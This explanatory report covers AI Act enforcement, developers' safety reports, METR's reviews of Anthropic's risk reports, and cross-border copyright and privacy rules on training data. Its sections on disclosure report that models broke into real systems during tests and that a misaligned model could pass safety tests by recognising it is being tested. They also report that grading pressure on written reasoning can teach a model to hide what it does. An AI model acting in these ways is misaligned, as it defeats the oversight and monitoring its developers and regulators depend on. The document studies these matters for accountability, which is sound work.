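The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get the access they needed to examine some models, including Mythos. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but ENISA is separate from the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluation.

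Forty specialists at the AI Office can question two companies closely, but they can't search for incidents on the companies' behalf. Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests alone to find six that mattered. The office therefore depends on developers to search and report what they find, or on victims and outside researchers to notice an attack. According to Euronews, the Act's independent scientific experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

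A company can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, but only if someone discovers that the information is wrong. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about test results and computing power. Building that capacity would probably do more for enforcement than another round of questions.

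The Commission has used new powers against large American technology companies before. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic before August 2027, it would be moving faster than it did under the Digital Services Act.

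## What outsiders can learn from published safety reports

Lawmakers in the EU and in the US states with frontier AI laws assume that someone will read developers' disclosures, notice unsafe practices and respond. This requires developers to disclose the relevant information accurately, and a reader who can judge it and has the power to act. If any of these conditions is missing, disclosure may not make anyone safer. For example, an honest report on a dangerous model does little good if the only people who understand it can't make the developer change anything.

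### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. It scores each company on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that the company either discloses adequately or doesn't. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risk tests; and 36 concern its release and use.

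*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

The drop in the average score exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators, making several harder to meet, and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted for the 2025 index agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

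Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

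Secrecy about compute makes compliance with the law harder to check, because the EU and California both use compute thresholds. Without a published figure, outsiders have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's to work out whether a developer should have notified the European Commission.

Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. Readers can infer little from this about the effect of the law, because the EU duties had applied for only four months when the index came out and S.B. 53 was not yet in force. The index also measures only public disclosure, so a company with an unsafe model could score 100.

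Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosing information privately rather than publicly.

S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, but they can word them cautiously. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and an older safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and said it had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

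### Is the information accurate?

A developer can publish false claims about its safeguards without lying, because it may not know how well they work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. It hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's earlier account of the classifier would have been too confident in the classifier.

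Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins was also incomplete. The company had reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, Anthropic found some that the search had missed. These showed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found nothing else as serious. The company found its mistake because it was preparing evidence for an outsider, which is a good argument for involving outsiders.

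Wording can mislead even when the figures are right. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

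Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for acceleration from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But after reading the private version of the risk report, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Accurate information can also arrive too late to be useful. According to Moody (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of the wiki for months before it disclosed it.

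### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how difficult it is for even expert readers to judge a safety report. The subject was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company supported its low estimate of the risk with several claims, including these:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
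- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that the company has failed to detect, is very unlikely.
- If a model does have such misalignment, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

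The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Passing a company's safety tests is stronger evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would be likely to fail them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If it would pass 90% of the time, the same reported result reduces the chance only to about 9.5%.

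A misaligned model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and pass by behaving better than usual. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more.

METR still agreed in March that the risk was very low. It was more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But its reviewers lacked a relevant piece of evidence, because Anthropic had not yet discovered that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. The break-in happened during a test, so METR was still right about public use.

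METR became less confident in Anthropic's safeguards after reading the unpublished parts of the August report. The withheld examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and nobody could have worked this out from the public version.

A low estimate that depends on limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its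 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. These statements at least show readers how much of the argument is missing.

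### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much wider access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic no longer has a veto over what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

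Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shares it with evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. One evaluator, METR, gets more access and broader rights to publish than the others, which include SecureBio and Accenture.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The agreed scope could seriously limit an assessment if evidence of a problem leads outside it.

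Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

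METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free access to the company's models. It has also repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports. This is decent evidence that its staff are willing to be critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove supervisors whose findings it dislikes.

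### Who can act on a report

METR has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, but it can only recommend changes. The EU's AI Office can fine a company or restrict a model, but it has few specialists to judge the evidence. California's Attorney General can enforce a safety framework, but only as the company wrote it.

OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could compare them and complain about an apparent breach. The group had no legal power to make anyone act on its complaint.

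A company's interpretation of accurate facts can also mislead officials. Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this interpretation, according to criticism by Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

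Published reports can change what developers do even when no regulator is involved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that researchers at AI companies read competitors' reports to learn how those companies train and monitor models, but that the reports usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. Companies find it hard to share such detail privately for social and legal reasons, so they learn from each other mainly through publication.

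Five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic changed its public position on research acceleration, saying in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's findings may not have been the reason, because Anthropic based this statement on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

### Objections to disclosure

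Companies often object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since competitors who learned how Anthropic had sped up its research could do the same, and Amodei wants the industry to slow down. Confidential reporting deals with much of this problem. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full model report while the public gets at most a summary, so the public has to trust the AI Office's judgement.

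Publishing a weakness can also help attackers. If Anthropic had noticed the gap in its classifier early and announced it before fixing it, people seeking help with weapons would have known when to try. Describing the gap after the repair carries much less risk. Delay or redaction is therefore usually better than permanent secrecy, although some attacks will keep working on other companies' models after the repair.

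Another worry is that companies will produce paperwork without improving safety. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Audits, like those Illinois will require from 2028, can test specific claims, such as whether a company monitors all its internal agents. They are less useful for testing a claim that overall risk is low, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure overall risk.

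Cotra thinks most companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. Even in its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR didn't share its prompts or code.

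Disclosure can also penalise the most honest companies. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several embarrassing admissions from the August document. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had given unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. A company that published none of this would have given its critics less to quote. Anthropic's record would also look better if it had stopped searching after the first 141,000 transcripts.

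The index offers some evidence that companies gain little from being unusually open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

The EU code protects developers who report candidly to some extent, by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Requiring every developer to search its records would probably do more, because a company could no longer protect its reputation by not looking.

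### Matching reports to readers

| Document | Who can use it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model and its training | Researchers, customers and journalists | The same format from every company |
| Safety framework | Watchdog groups, and an authority that can enforce it | Precise promises and copies of earlier versions |
| Model report or risk report | Specialist evaluators and a technically skilled regulator | The unredacted text, the underlying evidence and access to the model |
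| Incident report | Security officials who can respond quickly | Enough detail to warn other possible victims |
| Audit report | Regulators and investors | An auditor independent of the company, and clear promises to check |

Qualified readers are hardest to find for model reports, because few people can judge them and many of those people work for the developers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A regulator without enough specialists could start with an independent evaluator's review, but the regulator would need the power to obtain whatever the company had redacted.

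## Training data that crosses borders

A developer can collect text in one country, copy it and train a model on it in another, and sell the model in a third. Suppose a company in Texas trains a model on the lyrics of German songs, on posts from a French forum where people discuss their illnesses under their own names, and on the archive of an American newspaper. It copies all of this from the web without asking anyone, trains in Texas, and sells the model in the United States and the EU. Lawmakers have chosen different events in this chain to regulate:

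| Law | What brings the company under it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright law of a given country | Copying a work, or making it available to the public, in that country | The rightholder, in court |
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | The AI Office |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Handling personal data through an EU establishment's activities, or in connection with serving or monitoring people in the EU | National data protection authorities, and the people affected |
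| California's AB 2013, on training data | Making a generative AI system available to Californians | Probably the Attorney General, since the law has no enforcement clause |

### Copyright depends on where the copying happens

To train on the lyrics, the company has to download, clean and store them, which creates copies on its computers in Texas. The Rome II Regulation requires courts in the EU to judge a copyright claim by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. But a country's copyright law normally covers only what happens on its own territory. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) concludes that the law of the place where training happens applies, which lets developers move training to countries with lenient laws.

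A German songwriter could therefore ask a Munich court to apply German law, but German law would not cover the copies in Texas. Google made this argument about Hungarian law at a hearing in March 2026, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*. But if the company first downloads the lyrics to a server in Frankfurt, German law covers that copy, even if the company then sends the files to Texas for training.

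American law covers the copies in Texas. This includes the German lyrics, because the US has agreed by treaty to protect foreign works. So the first question for all three items is what American law allows.

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, which a court decides by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The result is uncertain until a court rules.

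In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use because the purpose was to produce different writing. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. No appeals court reviewed his view of training, so other judges don't have to follow it. Two days after Alsup's ruling on training, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training without permission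 would be illegal in many cases.

The newspaper might do better than the authors. It could argue that readers use the model instead of buying the paper, and that it has lost licence fees other developers would have paid. Alsup also did not have to rule on models that repeat protected text to users, because the authors had not alleged that Anthropic's model did so.

A German songwriter can sue in the US without first registering the song there. But only owners who registered in time can receive statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. The Anthropic settlement likewise covered only registered books. A songwriter who hadn't registered would have to prove an actual loss, which is hard to do for one lyric in training data of trillions of words.

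### The EU exception and its opt-out

If the company had trained in the EU, it would have had a clearer rule to rely on. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, even for profit. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the definition of this mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 4 applies only if the company has lawful access to the works and the rightholder has not opted out. For works on the web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable, so that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can recognise it.

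Legislators wrote the exception before ChatGPT was released, and scholars disagree about how much of training it covers. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, thinks it can cover some steps but certainly not every stage from assembling a dataset to generating an output. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training is not in itself reproduction. If so, developers would not need an exception for it.

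The EU's Court of Justice has its first chance to rule on the use of publishers' articles to train AI in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and of repeating them in Gemini's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions on training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. He also did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's special right covers.

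Szpunar added that the mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would not allow developers to take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections. He accepted robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website, as a valid opt-out. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

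The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating, and Szpunar called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they may leave the question of training for a later case. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI pending at the court.

The opt-out has a practical weakness for song lyrics because a songwriter can block crawlers on a personal website, but the same lyrics may be on hundreds of fan sites that don't block them. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, defends the opt-out as a workable compromise but wants standard machine-readable signals and clear rules on when an opt-out is valid. Biga also argues that creators keep their copyright in what a model produces, even where the law gives developers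 wide freedom to train on their work. This helps songwriters less if they mainly want to be paid for the training.

### Recital 106 and training outside the EU

A Texas company that copied nothing in the EU but wants to sell its model there still needs the copyright policy that the AI Act requires, which must cover opt-outs in particular. According to recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place, because no provider should gain an advantage in the EU through "lower copyright standards".

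Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the AI Act is meant to cover training outside the EU, although for copyright purposes that training falls under the law of the country where it happens. Critics see this as exporting EU copyright law. A company whose training is lawful in Texas would have to follow European opt-outs there or give up the European market. Few developers would train a separate model for Europe, so the European rule could also determine what American users get.

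Another objection is that the claim to reach training abroad appears in the recital but not in Article 53, and recitals have less legal force than articles (*All AIs on the EU*, 2025). Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the company could argue that this law doesn't apply to its copies in Texas. On that reading, it could satisfy Article 53 and still ignore every opt-out.

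Defenders reply that the EU is setting a condition for selling a product, as it does for many other imports. The presentation *Copyright and wrong* describes the purpose as eliminating regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose a country for its weak rules. In a comparable case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the EU's ban on cosmetics tested on animals could cover tests done outside the EU if a company used the results to show that its product was safe to sell in the EU.

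This is a good answer to the complaint about exporting law, because the company can still train however Texas allows if it doesn't sell the model in Europe. But the cosmetics ban was in the articles of the regulation, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a recital can have the same legal effect. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) finds that the conflict between the EU's global ambitions and territorial copyright creates legal uncertainty for developers outside the EU. This uncertainty will probably last until the Court of Justice rules on recital 106.

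Even on the broad reading, the AI Office could fine the company for not having a proper policy, but the Act gives the songwriter no claim for compensation over the copies in Texas. Anyone can use a European Commission tool to report a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot based on the provider's own model. Only firms that build on a model can use the channel for complaints about the model itself.

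The American newspaper could also benefit from the European rule. American law doesn't let it opt out of training, so its protection depends on the uncertain fair use test. If the newspaper blocks AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, the European rule would require the company to respect that, even though the newspaper, the crawler and the computers are all in the United States.

### What the Code's Copyright chapter requires

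The Copyright chapter of the EU Code of Practice turns the policy into five commitments. A company that signs it must:

- write the policy down in a single document, put it into practice and assign responsibility for it
- keep its crawlers from getting around paywalls and similar protections, and exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial pirates
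- follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
- take technical measures to prevent its models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in its terms
- give rightholders a contact point for complaints.

The company doesn't have to publish the policy, though the chapter encourages it to publish a summary. To find out how the company treats opt-outs, a songwriter would often have to ask it.

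The chapter is stricter about the company's own crawling than about data it gets from others. If the company downloads a ready-made collection of web pages, the original sites' opt-outs may have been lost. Earlier drafts would have required signatories to check whether such collections respected the opt-outs. The final version has no separate commitment on this, though the general duty in Article 53 still applies.

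A company that follows the chapter can still be sued for copyright infringement, because the courts decide those claims. The AI Office decides whether the company met its duties under the Act.

### Does the model contain the lyrics?

If a finished model contains a copy of a rightholder's work, the rightholder can sue over what happens to the model in their own country, even if it was trained abroad.

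GEMA, the German society that collects fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers, won a copyright claim against OpenAI and its Irish subsidiary in November 2025. It had sued because ChatGPT could produce substantial parts of well-known German lyrics. The Munich I Regional Court inferred from these answers that the model had stored the lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*. It found infringement both in the model and in the answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court did not think Germany's version of the text and data mining exception covered storing the lyrics, since a company can analyse them for patterns without keeping the words.

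The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains. Developers can't easily remove a lyric from a trained model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests licences, retraining for later versions, or filters that block the lyrics in answers. GEMA has offered AI developers a licence since September 2024.

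OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The judgment is therefore not final, and the appeal court could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in a case about images. Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about the training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The judge therefore did not decide whether such training would infringe UK copyright.

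Getty also argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy". Under British law, a copy made abroad, such as a pirated DVD, counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an intangible article could be an infringing copy, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But the judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the photographs, so the model was not a copy of them.

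Getty has permission to appeal on this point, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the appeal as pending. Getty argues that an infringing copy doesn't need to contain a copy of the work. The judge said that the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). If Getty wins, a British rightholder could sue over the import of a model trained entirely in Texas. A company that kept its weights in Texas and only let British customers send prompts would have a good argument that it hadn't imported anything.

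The German and English courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The Munich judges saw answers that contained recognisable lyrics, while the London court had no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works. Models memorise a work more easily if it appears many times in the training data, which happens much more with popular songs than with a single photograph or newspaper article.

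The lyrics are therefore the Texas company's greatest copyright risk in Europe. The risk arises if a German user simply asks for a song and gets it back nearly word for word. Szpunar's test for Gemini's answers would not help the American newspaper, because the test concerns a right that the EU gives only to press publishers established there. The newspaper would have to rely on ordinary copyright in its articles.

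Szpunar's test is still a sign of how the court might treat a chatbot's answers. A publisher has no monopoly on facts, so a chatbot can report that someone wants to bring dolphins to a lake. It may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall to read the article, or repeats the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if this is part of its business model or it hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. For answers, it doesn't matter where the company trained the model, because a user in Budapest receives them in Budapest.

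### Personal data in the French forum posts

Forum posts are subject to privacy law as well as copyright, which protects their wording. Privacy law protects the person a post describes, even if the post is already public.

The GDPR applies to the Texas company if it has an office in the EU and handles the posts in the context of that office's activities. Even if the company has no EU office, the GDPR can apply when the company's use of the data relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour. The company could object that it finished training before it had any European customers. A regulator would answer that the company trained the model to sell it, including in Europe. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a company that planned a European release all along.

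In 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Clearview AI €20 million for collecting photographs of faces from the web, even though the American company had no office in the EU. Clearview did not comply, and the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million the next year. The law can apply to companies outside the EU, but a fine is hard to collect from one with no money or staff in Europe, while a developer with European customers has more to lose if it doesn't comply.

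The company needs a legal ground for using the posts. It would probably claim a legitimate interest, which requires it to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Using posts about illness is harder to justify, because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that the person it describes has "manifestly made public", so it may apply to a woman's post in an open forum about her own cancer, but not to her post about her brother's.

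The GDPR also requires the company to tell people that it uses their data, or at least to publish that information if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. People can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or ask for its deletion. They can also sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR harms them, a right the AI Act doesn't give them.

If a company has its main European office in Dublin, the Irish data protection authority leads the case, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, takes part because French people are affected. If the company has no office in the EU, the CNIL can act on its own.

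### When a model itself contains personal data

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. If the model contains none, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but it still covers personal data that users enter or the model outputs.

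The Board rejected the argument that a model is only numbers and therefore always anonymous. In its view, a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

1. someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data from the model
2. a user obtains such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident.

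A company that calls its model anonymous has to be able to prove it with documents, such as records of how it selected and cleaned the training data and how the model withstood attempts to extract that data. If a researcher gave the model a forum member's name and it answered with her diagnosis, copied from her post, the company could hardly call the model anonymous. The Munich court asked much the same question about song lyrics, but the Board's test is stricter because the company has to show that the model is unlikely to repeat the data, even if the authority hasn't caught it doing so.

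The Board also described what happens if the company had no right to use the posts in the first place:

- **The company keeps using a model that contains the data.** Whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful depends on the case. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, the breach counts against it.
- **Another firm uses a model that contains the data.** A Paris bank that builds on the model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should look more closely if an authority or court has already found a breach.
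- **The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The original breach should then not affect the lawfulness of using the model.

An authority can still punish the original breach in the third case, which otherwise seems generous because a company could train unlawfully, clean up the model and keep the benefits. The Board lists fines and orders to delete the unlawful data or even the whole model among the possible measures. Deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could hurt a company far more than the fine, so authorities will probably consider first whether retraining or filters would be enough.

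### Sending data between Europe, the United States and China

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but those restrictions probably don't apply when a company in Texas collects French posts itself. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer requires a sender who is subject to the GDPR and who passes data to a separate recipient abroad. In 2003, the Court of Justice ruled that putting personal data on a website was not in itself a transfer to every country where people could read it.

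If the company instead buys the archive from the French forum, the forum is a sender and the transfer rules apply. They also apply if the company's Irish subsidiary collects the posts and sends them to Texas. A company that asks for permission can therefore face more paperwork under the transfer rules than one that collects the posts directly without asking. The GDPR's other duties may apply in both cases.

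The simplest legal route for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. American companies join by promising to follow its privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that break the promise. Other companies can use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors because of American surveillance, so a careful company would have contract clauses ready as well.

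Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited Americans' dealings that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to sensitive data about many Americans. The threshold depends on the type of data. For example, the rule covers health data on more than 10,000 people and human genomic data on more than 100. It prohibits some transactions, such as selling the data, and allows others, such as hiring a contractor, under security conditions. It is separate from the cloud rule proposed under Order 14110, which concerned foreigners who trained models on American computers.

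None of the Texas company's three items would fall under the rule. The forum members are French, the lyrics are not personal data, and the rule generally exempts information that is already widely public. The rule could apply if the company also trained its model on the private health records of 20,000 Americans and sold access to a Chinese firm. The Justice Department discusses a very similar example, a chatbot that can reveal the health data it was trained on. If the company knows or should know that its model can do this, selling access to a covered customer can amount to selling the data. American security officials and European privacy regulators have therefore both accepted that a model can carry its training data across a border.

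### What developers publish about their training data

The AI Act's public summary of training content follows a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The company has to describe each kind of source:

- **Public datasets:** the company names the large ones and links to them.
- **Licensed data:** it states whether it has licences from rightholders and for what type of content, such as text or images. It doesn't have to name the rightholders.
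- **Data from its own crawlers:** it names the crawlers, gives the period of collection and describes the types of websites. It also lists the top 10% of domain names, measured by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data and synthetic data:** it states whether it trained on users' interactions with its services or on the output of other models.

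The company also reports its total amount of data in broad ranges and explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The highest range for text is above 10 trillion tokens, which would include Llama 3's 15.6 trillion.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It has no compute threshold. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets, including their sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, when it collected them, and whether it bought or licensed any. It also has to state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The musician and the forum member can learn different things from the two documents:

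| Training data | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| German lyrics | The domain of a lyrics site, if the company's crawler took enough from it; no song titles | That the datasets include copyrighted works |
| French forum posts | The forum's domain, if it is in the top 10%; otherwise only that the company crawled forums | That the datasets include personal information |
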